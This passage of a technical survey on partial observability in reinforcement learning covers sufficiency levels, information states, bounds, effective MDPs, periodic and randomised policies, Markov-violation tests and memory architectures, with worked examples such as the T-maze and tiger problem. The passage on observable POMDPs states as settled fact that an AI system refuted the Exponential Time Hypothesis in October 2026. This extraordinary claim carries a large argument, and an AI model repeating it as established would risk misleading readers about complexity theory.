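Li, Walsh and Littman worked out in 2006 which levels of sufficiency are safe for learning and planning. Walsh, Li and Littman restate the results in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*. Q-learning converges to an optimal policy on a Q*-sufficient representation of an MDP, but on a π*-sufficient one it can converge to estimates that rank the wrong action highest. Planning with a model built from the merged states can fail in the same way. Between these two levels are representations that preserve the best action and its value but not the values of the other actions. Planning on these is safe, and although Q-learning may never converge, the action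 it ranks highest is still optimal.

*State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables* (Jong and Stone, 2005) gives a small example of the failure. An agent makes two choices in a row, each between a solid and a dashed arrow, with undiscounted rewards.

- At the first choice, solid earns 0 and leads to room A, while dashed earns 1 and leads to room B.
- In room A, either arrow earns 3. In room B, solid earns 0 and dashed earns 1.

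The best plan starts with solid and earns a total of 3, while starting with dashed earns at most 2. Since dashed is an optimal choice in both rooms, a π*-sufficient representation may merge them. The merged room then has a single estimated value, v. At the first choice, solid looks worth 0 + v and dashed looks worth 1 + v, so the agent chooses dashed whatever v is and earns only 2. More training does not help, because v is already a correct average of the two rooms' values, and the agent needs to know each value separately.

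The merged representation can still express the best policy, so a method that compares whole policies would find it. There are only four policies to try, and the two that start with solid earn 3. Walsh and colleagues note that policy search may still be effective at this level. Jong and Stone instead let the agent ignore a variable only inside a self-contained routine. In a simulated taxi task, the passenger's destination affects how much the trip is worth, but it doesn't affect the best action until the passenger is aboard. The agent can therefore ignore the destination inside a routine for reaching the passenger, while the part of the agent that chooses between routines still has access to every variable. If ignoring the destination turns out to be a mistake, the agent can learn not to call the routine.

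Recent work shows that a learner can manage with less than Q*-sufficiency. Eberhard, Vernade and Muehlebach (2026), in *Commit to the Bit*, study a corridor of k squares that all look alike. From the start, stepping left ends the episode with a reward of −1. Each step into or along the corridor also gives −1, but leaving at the far end gives k, so going right is better, with a total reward of 0. Always going right needs no memory, but the squares' optimal values range from 1 at the entrance to k at the far end, so merging them breaks Q*-sufficiency. Ordinary Q-learning made no progress even in very short corridors.

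Eberhard and colleagues' remedy, Committed Q-learning, changes one line of the algorithm. When the agent enters a group of states that look alike, it picks an action and repeats it until the observation changes. The estimate for the corridor then settles at the value of its entrance square, which the agent needs to decide whether to go in. In the experiment, the method quickly found the best policy.

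They proved that it converges to the best memoryless policy under a condition called rewire-robustness, which is strictly weaker than Q*-sufficiency. The test for this condition is to change how the agent enters each merged group, using only mixtures of the existing entrances, and check whether the best policy for the altered problem is still best in the original. Jong and Stone's rooms fail because dashed would be the better first choice if solid led to room B and dashed to room A. A T-maze agent passes if it remembers its first observation along with its current one, but fails if it has no memory.

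The guarantee covers finite problems with noise-free observations in which every policy eventually ends the episode. Some such restriction is probably unavoidable, because finding the best memoryless policy is NP-complete in general (Littman 1994, cited by Eberhard and colleagues).

### Summaries that do without the belief

The levels describe what a representation may drop, but not what form it should take. A belief requires a full model of the world and a probability for every hidden state. For some problems, a much simpler representation works as well.

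In one example from Subramanian and colleagues, an operator runs a machine whose wear can't be seen during use. At each step the operator can keep running it, or stop and inspect it, then repair or replace it. The machine's condition after the last inspection and the time since then together form an information state. The belief is a function of these two numbers, but computing it requires the wear probabilities. An operator who doesn't know those probabilities can still use the two numbers as the state and learn by trial and error.

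Linear-quadratic-Gaussian control, or LQG, is the classic case in engineering. The state moves according to a linear equation, s′ = As + Ba + noise, and the sensor reports o = Cs + noise, where A, B and C are fixed matrices and both noises are Gaussian. The cost is a quadratic function of the state and the action. The belief is also Gaussian, with a mean and a spread, but Subramanian and colleagues list the mean alone, ŝ = E[s | h], as an information state.

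A robot on a line shows why the spread drops out. Suppose it wants to be at 0, pays the square of its distance from 0 after its move, and estimates its position as ŝ = 3 with variance v. If it moves by a, its expected cost is

(3 + a)² + v.

The best move is −3 whether v is 1 or 4. Greater uncertainty makes the expected outcome worse, but by an amount that no choice of move can change. The robot can't reduce v either, because in an LQG problem the way the variance changes over time doesn't depend on the actions or the readings, so a designer can compute it in advance. In the tiger problem, by contrast, listening lowers the reward now but reduces uncertainty for later decisions. The mean would no longer be enough to choose the robot's best move if its sensor worked better near a lamp, or if there were a cliff on one side of the target.

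Predictive state representations describe the present entirely by forecasts of what the agent could observe. A test is a sequence of actions and observations, such as "listen, hear the tiger on the left". Its probability, given the history, is the chance of getting those observations if the agent takes those actions. The representation stores the probabilities of a few core tests, chosen so that the probabilities of all other tests can be calculated from them.

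In the tiger problem, for as long as the agent only listens, one test is enough. Let p be the probability of hearing the tiger on the left at the next listen. If b is the belief that the tiger is there,

p = 0.85b + 0.15(1 − b) = 0.15 + 0.7b,

so each p corresponds to exactly one b. The agent can also update p without going through b. After it hears "left", the new value is

p′ = 1 − 0.1275 / p.

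Starting from 0.5, this gives 0.745 and then 0.829, which correspond to the earlier beliefs of 0.85 and 0.970. The calculation doesn't refer to a tiger. The same idea works in general because the probability of any test is a weighted average of its probabilities in each hidden state, Σₛ b(s) Pr(test | s). An agent therefore never needs more core tests than there are hidden states, and sometimes it needs fewer.

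Because tests concern things the agent can count in its own records, it can estimate the representation from data without guessing at hidden states. A drawback is that the representation sits at the observation-predictive level, so it keeps the clock. Subramanian and colleagues also point out that predictive state representations are sufficient for future observations but not necessarily for rewards. In the T-maze, the colour of the start square has no effect on anything the agent will see afterwards if the episode ends at the turn, so a representation built to forecast only squares and clock readings would keep the clock and drop the colour. Treating the reward as part of the observation fixes this.

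### When the conditions hold only roughly

A representation learned from data will satisfy the two conditions only approximately. Subramanian and colleagues call it an approximate information state if its forecast of the expected reward is never off by more than ε and its forecast of its own next value is never off by more than δ. The simplest of several ways to measure the second error is to add up the absolute differences between the true and forecast probabilities over all values of z′, which gives a number between 0 and 2.

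Let α be the largest possible gap between the true optimal value and the value that a planner computes from z. The earlier backwards argument now picks up an error at each step:

α ≤ ε + γ · ½δ · span(V̂) + γα.

The first term is the error in the reward. In the second, V̂ is the value function the planner computes, and span(V̂) is its highest value minus its lowest. A forecast that is off by δ puts a probability of ½δ in the wrong place, and each misplaced bit can change the value by at most the span. The last term is the error inherited from the next step. Solving for α, and using the fact that values can differ by at most span(r)/(1 − γ), where span(r) is the highest reward minus the lowest, gives a bound on the loss:

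V*(h) − V^π(h) ≤ 2ε/(1 − γ) + γδ span(r)/(1 − γ)².

Here V* is the best value that any policy achieves from the history h, and V^π is the value of the policy that the planner estimates to be best. The factor of 2 arises because the planner may underestimate the value of the best policy and overestimate the value of the one it chooses.

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, so that span(r) = 1, and the errors are ε = δ = 0.01. With γ = 0.9, the bound is 0.2 + 0.9 = 1.1. The total value can be at most 10, so the agent loses no more than 11 per cent of the maximum. With γ = 0.99, the same errors give a bound of 2 + 99 = 101, which guarantees nothing because the total value can be at most 100. To get back to 11 per cent, both errors would have to fall to about 0.001. Errors in self-prediction account for most of the bound, because they recur at every step and each one distorts the value of everything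 after it. Subramanian and colleagues improved on an earlier bound for merged states that had the cube of 1 − γ in the denominator rather than the square, a hundredfold difference at γ = 0.99.

The bound covers the worst case over all histories, so it can be far larger than the actual loss. In the T-maze, for example, the agent needs only the pair (colour, whether the agent is at the junction). In the corridor, the chance that the next square is the junction is either 0 or 1, and the pair doesn't determine which. The best single forecast is one half, so δ = 1. With γ = 0.98 the bound comes to 2,450, although the agent can earn at most 1 in this maze and the actual loss is zero. A large bound is therefore hardly evidence against a representation, though a small one does guarantee that the loss is small.

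### When a window of recent steps is nearly enough

The simplest summary is a record of the last k observations and actions. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states that this is typically enough to restore the Markov property. It is not enough in the T-maze unless k spans the whole corridor. Such a record works only if old information stops mattering or newer observations replace it.

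We can judge whether the last k steps are enough by comparing two observers. One has the full history and computes the correct belief. The other started k steps ago with equal probabilities for all states and has updated on what happened since. If their beliefs are now nearly the same, a policy based on the last k steps can do nearly as well as one based on the full history. This convergence of beliefs is called filter stability, the same property that lets later observations correct a wrong starting belief.

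Earlier guarantees of this kind required the world itself to blur its past, whatever the agent did. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*, put the requirement on the sensor instead, which a designer can often improve by adding or upgrading hardware. They call a problem observable if different beliefs always lead to different forecasts of the next observation:

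Σₒ |Pr(o | b) − Pr(o | b′)| ≥ κ Σₛ |b(s) − b′(s)| for all beliefs b and b′,

with κ greater than 0. A sensor that reports the true state half the time and a random one otherwise has κ = 0.5. If every step in the tiger problem came with a hearing, κ would be 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.7.

They proved that the expected gap between the two observers' beliefs then shrinks exponentially with the length of the window. Leaving constants aside, after k steps it is at most

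(1 − κ⁴)ᵏ S,

where S is the number of states. The fourth power makes sensor quality very important, since halving κ makes the necessary window about sixteen times as long. The size of the problem matters much less. The window has to grow only with the logarithm of S and of the horizon H, so doubling the horizon adds a fixed number of steps. Previous results had shown only that the gap shrinks polynomially, and the window would then have had to grow as a power of H.

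A short window makes planning cheaper because there are fewer possible contents to plan for. With A actions and O observations, the planner of Golowich and colleagues takes time

H (OA)^(C log(SH/η)/κ⁴),

where η is the loss the designer will accept and C is a constant. The exponent is essentially the length of the window. This growth is quasipolynomial, faster than any polynomial but far slower than exponential. It can still be impractical: with three actions and two observations, a window of ten steps already has about 60 million possible contents.

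The assumption excludes many problems. In the corridor of the T-maze, an agent that is sure of blue and an agent that is sure of red expect the same next observation, so κ = 0 and the theorem does not apply. A short window does fail there, but the assumption also excludes problems where one works. A single frame of Breakout shows the ball's position but not its direction, so κ = 0 again, even though two frames show both. The assumption cannot hold when there are fewer possible observations than states, which excludes the office robot and most other agents with a narrow view. Golowich and colleagues leave open whether a version that looks several steps ahead would do better.

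They also gave a matching lower bound, which suggested that no planner could be much faster on observable problems. It assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026 with a machine-checked proof, as Lance Fortnow described that month in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. The lower bound is still valid as a conditional statement, but because its assumption is false, it no longer limits how fast a planner can be. The same is true of a companion result, which had indicated that it is not enough for the sensor to distinguish every pair of states without distinguishing every pair of beliefs. The refutation removes this argument against a faster planner but does not supply one. Neither the guarantee for windows nor the proof that planning in unrestricted POMDPs is PSPACE-complete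 relied on the hypothesis.

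## What goes wrong when an observation is treated as the state?

Many learning agents use a method designed for an MDP, such as Q-learning, but give it the latest observation instead of the state. The method still returns values and a policy, but these are for a different problem from the one the agent faces. Allen and colleagues call this fictitious problem the effective MDP.

The states of the effective MDP are the observations. Several hidden states may lie behind an observation o, and the effective MDP averages over them:

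R̂(o, a) = Σₛ Pr(s | o) R(s, a)

T̂(o, a, o′) = Σₛ Pr(s | o) Σₛ′ T(s, a, s′) O(s′, a, o′).

The weight Pr(s | o) is the fraction of time steps with observation o in which the hidden state is s, with later steps counting less if γ is below 1.

In the T-maze with ten steps to the junction, an agent that always walks forward crosses nine corridor squares, and only the last is next to the junction. With γ close to 1, each step in the corridor of the effective MDP therefore leads to the junction with probability 1/9, so the walk might take two steps or fifty. Both colours lead into the same corridor, and nothing after that depends on which colour came first, so turning up at the junction finds the goal half the time. An agent that solved this MDP perfectly would still conclude that no policy succeeds more than half the time.

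### Weights that depend on the policy

The weights Pr(s | o) depend on the agent's policy, because the policy determines which hidden states the agent visits. In a true MDP, by contrast, the rewards and transition probabilities don't depend on what the agent does in other states.

Suppose there are two rooms, A and B, that look the same. The left door is open in A and the right door is open in B, and each leads to the other room. Going through an open door earns 1, while trying a locked one earns −1 and leaves the agent where it is. Let γ = 0.9, and let the agent explore by trying the left door 80 per cent of the time. It leaves A quickly and B slowly, so it spends 20 per cent of its time in A and 80 per cent in B. The average rewards are

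R̂(left) = 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6

R̂(right) = 0.2 × (−1) + 0.8 × 1 = 0.6.

Every action leads back to the same observation, so only these rewards matter. Q-learning learns to always try the right-hand door and predicts a value of 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6. In the real rooms, an agent with this policy gets out of B at most once and then tries a locked door forever, for a discounted total of −8 or −10. If it had mostly tried the right-hand door while exploring, it would have learned to go left, with an equally bad result. The learned policy suits the mixture of rooms the agent saw while exploring, but following that policy changes how often the agent is in each room.

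Sinha, Geist and Mahajan (2024), in *Periodic agent-state based Q-learning for POMDPs*, proved that this behaviour is general. Q-learning on any summary z that the agent updates step by step converges to the solution of an effective MDP, which weights the hidden states by their long-run frequencies under the exploration policy. The result requires a fixed exploration policy that keeps trying every action for every z, and a learning rate that shrinks at a suitable pace. Any exploration policy that meets these conditions leads to the same values in a true MDP, but when the summary is incomplete, different policies can lead to different values, and more data from the same policy will not remove the difference.

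They tested this on a problem with six hidden states and two observations. The best fixed deterministic rule on the current observation is worth 2.633. The agent explored in three ways, choosing the first of its two actions with these probabilities:

| First observation | Second observation | Value of the learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.064 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 2.633 |

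Only the third way led to the best rule, and the agent could not have told from its own value estimates which way to choose. In practice, agents usually explore with a policy based on their current estimates, which the theorem does not cover. The weights then change as the estimates change, so the MDP the agent is trying to solve changes as it learns.

### Rules that change with time

In the two rooms, even an ideal learner that starts in A earns at most −8 if it always takes the same action. If it alternates between left and right, it goes through an open door every time and earns 10, although it still can't tell the rooms apart. Tossing a fair coin at each step earns 0 on average. So a time-varying rule and a randomised rule both beat every fixed deterministic one. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan reported both effects in 1994, and *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (Sinha and Mahajan, 2024)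 gives an example of each.

In the first example, an agent starts at position 1 on a line of positions numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and observes only whether its position is odd or even. Action 0 is correct at positions 1, 2, 4, 7, 11 and so on, with gaps that grow by one, and action 1 is correct everywhere else. A correct action earns 1 and moves the agent forward one position, while a wrong one earns −1 and sends it back to position 1.

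This world is deterministic, so an agent that counts its steps always knows where it is. It earns 1 at every step, for a discounted total of 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9. An agent that acts on the current observation alone has only four fixed deterministic rules to choose from. The two that choose action 1 at odd positions fail at position 1 forever. The results for the other two are as follows.

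- With action 0 everywhere, the agent gets positions 1 and 2 right and position 3 wrong, then starts again. The rewards are 1, 1, −1, repeated, and their discounted sum is (1 + γ − γ²)/(1 − γ³), or 4.02.
- With action 0 at odd positions and action 1 at even ones, the agent already fails at position 2. The rewards are 1, −1, repeated, which gives 1/(1 + γ), or 0.53.

The best fixed rule therefore earns about 4.0 out of a possible 10. A search over the probabilities of the two actions found that randomising hardly helps here.

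A list of actions fixed in advance would earn the full 10, but such a list never ends, so an agent cannot learn it entry by entry. As a compromise, Sinha, Mahajan and Geist propose a periodic rule, which cycles through L different rules. They searched all deterministic periodic rules up to L = 10. The best value was 7.48 for a period of three, 8.81 for five and 9.61 for nine. With a period of three, the agent can get five steps right and the sixth wrong, which returns it to position 1 just as its cycle restarts. A longer period can be worse, as a period of four gives only 6.18.

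A periodic rule can also solve a T-maze whose corridor has an even number of squares. The agent sets off at once after seeing one colour and waits one step after seeing the other. In the corridor it repeatedly walks two squares and pauses for one step. The colour therefore determines the point in this three-step cycle at which the agent reaches the junction, and the rule for that point determines which way it turns. Sinha and colleagues conclude that time-variation is a different resource from memory. The agent does need a clock that counts to three, though, and they acknowledge that adding the clock reading to z would give the same rule. The agent stores the colour in its arrival time rather than in the clock, much as the robot arm could store a fact in its pose.

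Even when an agent learns a periodic rule, which rule it learns still depends on how it explores. In the problem with six hidden states, the best rule of period two is worth 6.793, far more than the best fixed rule. With different ways of exploring, the agent learned periodic rules worth 6.793, 1.064 or 0.532.

### Rules that toss a coin

Sinha and Mahajan's second example has three hidden states, and the agent gets the same observation in all of them, so a fixed deterministic rule has to repeat one action forever. Action 1 earns −0.5 in every state, while action 0 earns −1, 0 or 2 depending on the state. With γ = 0.9, the best fixed policy chooses action 1 with a probability of about 0.39 and beats both deterministic rules.

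Ordinary Q-learning cannot find such a policy because it always ends by choosing the action with the highest estimate. Sinha, Geist and Mahajan (2025), in *Convergence of regularized agent-state-based Q-learning in POMDPs*, extended the convergence proof to a version that pays the agent a bonus for randomness. Its policy is

π(a | z) = exp(βQ(z, a)) / Σₐ′ exp(βQ(z, a′)),

where a smaller β means more randomness. This version also converges to the solution of an effective MDP that depends on exploration. They count the randomised policy as a big advantage, but the amount of randomness depends on β and the estimates, and it need not be the amount the problem calls for. In the two rooms, with β = 1 and exploration that favours the left door 80 per cent of the time, the agent learns to choose the right door with a probability of 0.77. It then loses about 0.29 a step in the long run. That is much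 better than losing 1 a step with the deterministic rule, but worse than breaking even with a fair coin.

### Why an information state closes both gaps

Neither gain is possible when z is an information state, which predicts the reward and its own next value as well as the whole history does. The Bellman equation then holds for z, and each action has a single optimal value Q*(z, a) whatever the time and however the agent reached z. An action that is best for z today is also best for z tomorrow, so changing the rule over time gains nothing. If the agent randomises, its value is a weighted average,

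Σₐ π(a | z) Q*(z, a),

which can't exceed the largest Q*(z, a).

The two rooms violate both parts of this argument. First, the time tells the agent something that the observation does not. After an odd number of successful moves from A, for example, it must be in B. Second, the value of a random choice is not a weighted average of the values of the deterministic ones. If the agent tries the left door with probability p, its reward per step in the long run is

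4p(1 − p) − 1.

This is −1 at p = 0 and p = 1, but 0 at p = ½. Changing p changes both what the agent does in a room and how often it is in each room.

Sinha and Mahajan compare the agent to a team whose members act one after another without sharing everything they know. The agent loses some information at each step, so choosing the best rule means coordinating the members in advance. They prove that randomising gives the agent no further benefit if the rule may change at every step. They also give a method that uses a model of the world to find the best time-varying rule by planning over the joint probabilities of s and z. In a later paper with Geist, they call this method intractable for all but small toy problems.

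### Two estimates that should agree

An agent without access to the hidden state can still detect that its observations don't satisfy the Markov property. Allen and colleagues do this by comparing two estimates of the same policy's value, only one of which assumes that property.

The first way is to average full returns. The agent waits until the episode ends, adds up the discounted rewards that followed each observation, and averages the totals for each observation. This makes no assumption about what the observation contains. The second way, one-step temporal-difference learning, or TD, updates the estimate after every step:

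V(o) ← V(o) + α [ r + γV(o′) − V(o) ].

Here V(o′) stands in for all the rewards still to come. This is harmless if observations are Markov, because what follows o′ then doesn't depend on what came before it. Otherwise, V(o′) averages over different pasts, including some that are incompatible with the o the agent has just seen.

In the T-maze with no discounting, an agent that always turns up has an average return of 1 from blue, where the goal is up, and 0 from red.

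One-step learning is easiest to follow backwards. At the junction, turning up succeeds in half of all episodes, so V(junction) = ½. With nine corridor squares,

V(corridor) = (8/9) V(corridor) + (1/9) V(junction),

so V(corridor) = ½ too. Both colours lead to the corridor, so both have a value of ½.

| Observation | Average of full returns | One-step learning |
|---|---|---|
| Blue | 1 | ½ |
| Red | 0 | ½ |
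| Corridor | ½ | ½ |
| Junction | ½ | ½ |

The estimates differ on the start square, where the agent sees the fact it will need later, but match at the junction, where it no longer has that fact.

Between these two methods lies a family known as TD(λ), with λ between 0 and 1. It takes n real rewards before switching to an estimate, and gives each n a weight of (1 − λ)λⁿ⁻¹. One-step learning is λ = 0, and averaging full returns is λ = 1. The λ-discrepancy is the size of the difference between the action values from two settings:

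Λ = ‖Q^λ₁ − Q^λ₂‖.

The two λ settings should be far apart. In the T-maze, only returns that reach past the junction differ between blue and red, and these have a total weight of λᴺ, so V(blue) = ½ + ½λᴺ. With N = 10, this is 0.80 at λ = 0.95 but only 0.5005 at λ = 0.5, almost the same as with one-step learning. When Allen and colleagues tuned the two settings for larger tasks, the best values were also far apart, close to 0 and 1.

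The result also depends on how the norm ‖·‖ weights the observations. The start square accounts for only one step in eleven, so the root-mean-square difference over all steps is 0.15, while the largest difference is 0.5. They weighted the observations equally when they calculated the discrepancy exactly and used it to train a memory, because weighting by visits gave less consistent results in the T-maze.

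### Blind spots and false alarms

If each observation can come from only one hidden state, the discrepancy is zero for every policy. Allen and colleagues proved that if any policy has a non-zero discrepancy, almost all policies do. The exceptions have measure zero, so a policy drawn at random has probability zero of being one.

In the T-maze, if the agent goes up with probability p, full returns give p for blue and 1 − p for red, while one-step learning gives ½ for both. The estimates differ by |p − ½|, so they agree only when p = ½. The proof is similar. The discrepancy comes from an analytic function of the policy's probabilities, and such a function is either zero everywhere or nonzero almost everywhere.

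The theorem does not rule out problems that have hidden states but zero discrepancy for every policy. Such a problem is harmless if the hidden states behind an observation always occur in the same proportions, whatever came before. The agent can then treat the difference between them as chance, and the problem is equivalent to an MDP.

The other kind is a real blind spot. In a small environment called Parity Check, the agent sees two colours in turn and then has to go up or down. Up is right if the colours belong to the same family, such as red and pink, and down is right otherwise. Neither colour alone reveals anything about the right choice, and the rewards are symmetric. Both methods therefore estimate zero for every observation, even though the agent needs memory to do better than chance.

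The suggested remedy is to give the agent a small, randomly chosen memory and measure the discrepancy again. If the agent remembers the first colour, then seeing the second determines how the episode will end, and a value estimate based on full returns reflects this. One-step learning relies on the estimated value at the junction, where the first colour alone predicts nothing, so its estimate stays at zero. In Parity Check, almost any randomly chosen one-bit memory revealed a discrepancy. Allen and colleagues consider environments like this rare, since slightly changing their probabilities or rewards also produces a discrepancy.

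A non-zero discrepancy shows that the value estimates rely on a false assumption, which may or may not lead to a wrong action, so it doesn't show that the agent needs memory. For example, an agent needs no memory to follow a straight corridor to a goal at its end. But if the corridor has ten identical squares, the reward is 1 and γ = 0.9, full returns give the corridor a value of 0.59, while one-step learning gives 0.39. (Both figures weight the squares by discounted visits.) The one-step value is lower because in the effective MDP the agent may take much longer than ten steps to reach the goal.

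### Using the discrepancy to train a memory

The discrepancy shows that the observation is missing something, but not what the agent should remember. To find that out, Allen and colleagues add the contents of a memory to the observation and adjust the memory until the two estimates agree.

They first tried this on small problems where they could calculate everything exactly, including the T-maze and the tiger problem. They generated random policies, picked the one with the largest discrepancy, and changed the memory step by step to reduce that discrepancy. They then trained a policy that used the memory. Policies trained with these memories scored higher than memoryless ones, including in Parity Check, where training without memory did no better than acting at random.

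For larger problems, they used a recurrent neural network trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard method for improving a policy in small steps. The network's memory z feeds two value estimates with different settings of λ, and training adds a penalty for their disagreement:

L = E[(V^λ₁(z) − V^λ₂(z))²].

The network still has to predict rewards as well, so it can't simply satisfy the penalty by making both estimates zero.

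They compared this agent with an ordinary recurrent agent and one without memory on four tasks, with 30 runs each. The tasks were Battleship, a version of Pac-Man in which the player senses only its immediate surroundings, and two versions of RockSample, in which a rover uses an unreliable sensor to decide which rocks are worth collecting. The agent with the penalty learned faster and finished with a significantly higher score on all four. On the larger RockSample map, the other agents learned to leave at once for a reward of 10 and never improved on that.

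The improvement seems to come from the penalty, not the second value estimate. The search for good settings included agents with two estimates and no penalty but never selected them. On the small problems, the ordinary recurrent agent was already almost optimal, so the penalty could not improve it much.

The theory doesn't fully explain these results. The theorems apply to estimates that have converged, but the penalty compares estimates that are still changing, and these can differ even in a true MDP. Allen and colleagues acknowledge this and leave open why the method works so well.

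### Testing recorded data

Computing the λ-discrepancy requires value estimates for a particular policy. A designer who has only recordings can instead test the Markov property directly. In *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data*, Shi, Wan and colleagues (2020) present what they believe is the first valid statistical test of this property on recorded sequences of decisions.

Their test looks for a link between past and future that the present doesn't explain. One model predicts the future from the present observation and action, and another model reconstructs the past from them. If the Markov property holds, the errors of the two models are unrelated:

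E[(f(future) − forecast of f) × (g(past) − reconstruction of g)] = 0.

Here f and g are functions of the data, and the test uses 100 random pairs of them over gaps of different lengths. The equation holds as long as at least one of the two machine-learning models is right, which makes the test less sensitive to errors in them. The test assumes that whoever chose the recorded actions followed a fixed rule based on the present observation.

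The test can also help choose the window length. The designer first tests single observations, then pairs, and so on, and stops at the first length for which the test finds no violation. If the test finds violations at every length up to some limit, the designer treats the problem as a POMDP.

Shi and colleagues applied this to eight weeks of hourly records from six people with type 1 diabetes. The observations covered blood glucose, meals and exercise, and the actions were insulin doses. The p-values for windows of one to four hours were 0, 0, 0.001 and 0.068, so they chose four hours, the first window with a p-value above their threshold of 0.01. The policy that used four hours of history also had the best estimated value, −52.6, compared with −90.8 for one hour. The evidence that one hour is too short is stronger than the evidence for choosing four. With a threshold of 0.1, they would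 have gone on to test longer windows, and the policy that used eight hours had an estimated value of −54.9, close to that of the four-hour policy. These values were also estimated from the existing records, without using the policies to treat anyone.

They also simulated the tiger problem with 70 per cent accurate hearing, where no window restores the Markov property. At a threshold of 0.1, the test detected a violation more than half the time in almost all settings. It detected violations less often as the window grew, so the procedure could accept a window that is too short. When they added the tiger's true position to the observation, the false alarm rate stayed close to the intended level.

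Even when a test correctly detects a violation, memory may not improve the agent's actions. With enough data, a test would find a violation for the robot arm that grasps objects of unknown mass, because earlier movements help to predict the next one. But the arm doesn't need to remember the mass.

A test of this kind detects a violation but doesn't measure its size. *Quantifying First-Order Markov Violations in Noisy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) measures it with a method from causal discovery, but the version used there assumes linear relationships. Mysore (2026), in *Prediction-Based Markov Violation Scores for Detecting Non-Markovian Observations in Reinforcement Learning*, tries to avoid that limit. A flexible model called a random forest first predicts the next observation from the present observation and action. Two linear models then try to predict what is left over, one from the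 present alone and one from the present and the two steps before it. The score is the fraction by which the earlier steps reduce the error:

score = (error without history − error with history) / error without history,

with negative results set to zero.

Mysore trained agents on six simulated control tasks with up to three algorithms each, for a total of 16 combinations, and added noise that carried over from one step to the next. When the agents trained with the noise, their rewards fell significantly in 13 combinations. The score was much less reliable, rising with the strength of the carry-over in seven combinations, mostly simulated walking bodies with many sensor readings, but falling in eight. Mysore's explanation is that when there are few readings, the random forest picks up the noise pattern in the first stage, leaving nothing for the second stage to detect.

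A low score is weak evidence that an observation is enough. The score was also near zero whenever the actions came from an untrained policy, even though the same noise was present in those recordings. These low scores look more like missed violations, though Mysore presents them as evidence that the score does not raise false alarms. The score covers only the present and the two steps before it, so it could not detect that the reward at the end of a T-maze depends on a colour seen ten steps earlier.

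A high score can still be useful. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, Mysore hid part of the state and used the score to decide whether to give the policy some history. The score detected the problem, and adding history recovered all the lost reward. When training takes little compute, a designer could learn the same thing by training one policy with history and one without, then comparing their rewards.

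## Which training objectives produce a sufficient state?

A designer who gives an agent some history still has to choose an architecture and a training objective. The architecture determines how the past reaches the policy. The training objective, the quantity that training raises or lowers, determines how much of that past ends up in the representation z.

### Stacks, recurrent networks and transformers

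The simplest architecture hands the policy the last k frames at once:

zₜ = (oₜ₋ₖ₊₁, …, oₜ).

The first deep-learning Atari agents worked this way. Mnih and colleagues' 2013 agent fed a few consecutive screens into a neural network that estimated the value of each joystick move. Stacking needs no training of its own and is still common. In *Observation-Grounded Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning for Visual Continuous Control*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026) treat a simulated robot's last three camera frames as the state. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes such a stack as an approximation to a sufficient statistic, a summary that loses nothing relevant. The approximation is reasonable for a moving ball but not for the T-maze.

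A recurrent network has a memory of fixed size and updates it at every step:

zₜ = f(zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ).

f is usually an LSTM or a gated recurrent unit (GRU), which is a lighter design. Both have gates that control how much of the old memory each step overwrites. Both are also slow to train. Most strong Atari agents learn from stored experience, and a recurrent agent can't recompute z for one stored step without also processing the frames before that step.

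Clark, Evers and Hare (2025), in *Recurrent Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Have to be Slow*, avoid most of this work. They run each old frame once through a fixed image network, store the result, and feed the last 160 results to an LSTM. Adding this memory to a leading agent that had none raised its score across the Atari games by 35.6 per cent, so a short stack of frames had omitted useful information. The gain varied widely between games, and some didn't improve. On a five-game subset, training took 84 per cent less time than with an ordinary LSTM, even though the ordinary one looked back only 20 steps.

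A transformer stores the full window of past steps and calculates at each step which of them to use. It can read the colour of the start square directly, but the computation it needs grows with the square of the window's length. *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that recurrent networks and transformers are the most widely used kinds of memory, and that transformers have had a more modest effect here than in language. In *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability* (2025), replacing a GRU with a transformer lowered the score in every comparison. Ni and colleagues advise starting with a recurrent network when part of the state is hidden.

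### What the architecture leaves open

A recurrent network can represent a sufficient state, but the training objective determines whether it learns one. In the T-maze, the network could remember the colour until the junction, or it could fill its memory with readings from the clock on the wall.

The memory itself may not need training, though. Wang, He and Jin (2026), in *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, gave recurrent networks random weights, froze them, and trained only the layers around them. To see why this can work, take a memory of one number that decays by 1 per cent a step:

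zₜ = 0.99zₜ₋₁ + oₜ.

If the cue is +1 or −1 and everything after it is zero, z is only about ±0.08 after 256 steps, but its sign is still clear and a later layer can learn to amplify z. In a task of this kind, a frozen linear network recalled the cue every time at delays of up to 256 steps, and a trained one did so up to 512. On 18 other memory tasks, the frozen network averaged 0.464 and the trained one 0.458. A frozen GRU reached only 89 per cent of the trained GRU's score.

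A frozen memory holds a blurred copy of everything, and the trained layers extract the information that helps the agent earn reward. Selection therefore still depends on the objective, but it happens when the agent reads the memory rather than when it writes to memory. When Wang and colleagues also froze the layers that mix the memory's contents, the linear network's score fell from 0.464 to 0.392. They also cite an earlier study in which frozen networks failed at tasks that required counting.

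No objective can supply what the history never contained. Meng, Austin and Achim (2026), in *Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability*, separate this loss from the losses that better training could remove. For two actions, let δ(s) be the difference between their costs in the hidden state s. An agent that makes the best possible use of the history h still does worse than one that sees s, by an average of

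D(h) = ½ ( E[|δ(s)|] − |E[δ(s)]| ),

where both averages are over the hidden states that h leaves possible. Take a T-maze whose sign is wrong one time in ten. A wrong turn costs 1, so δ is always +1 or −1, and the two averages are 1 and 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The loss is therefore 0.1, which is the one failure in ten that perfect memory can't prevent.

### Three objectives that look alike

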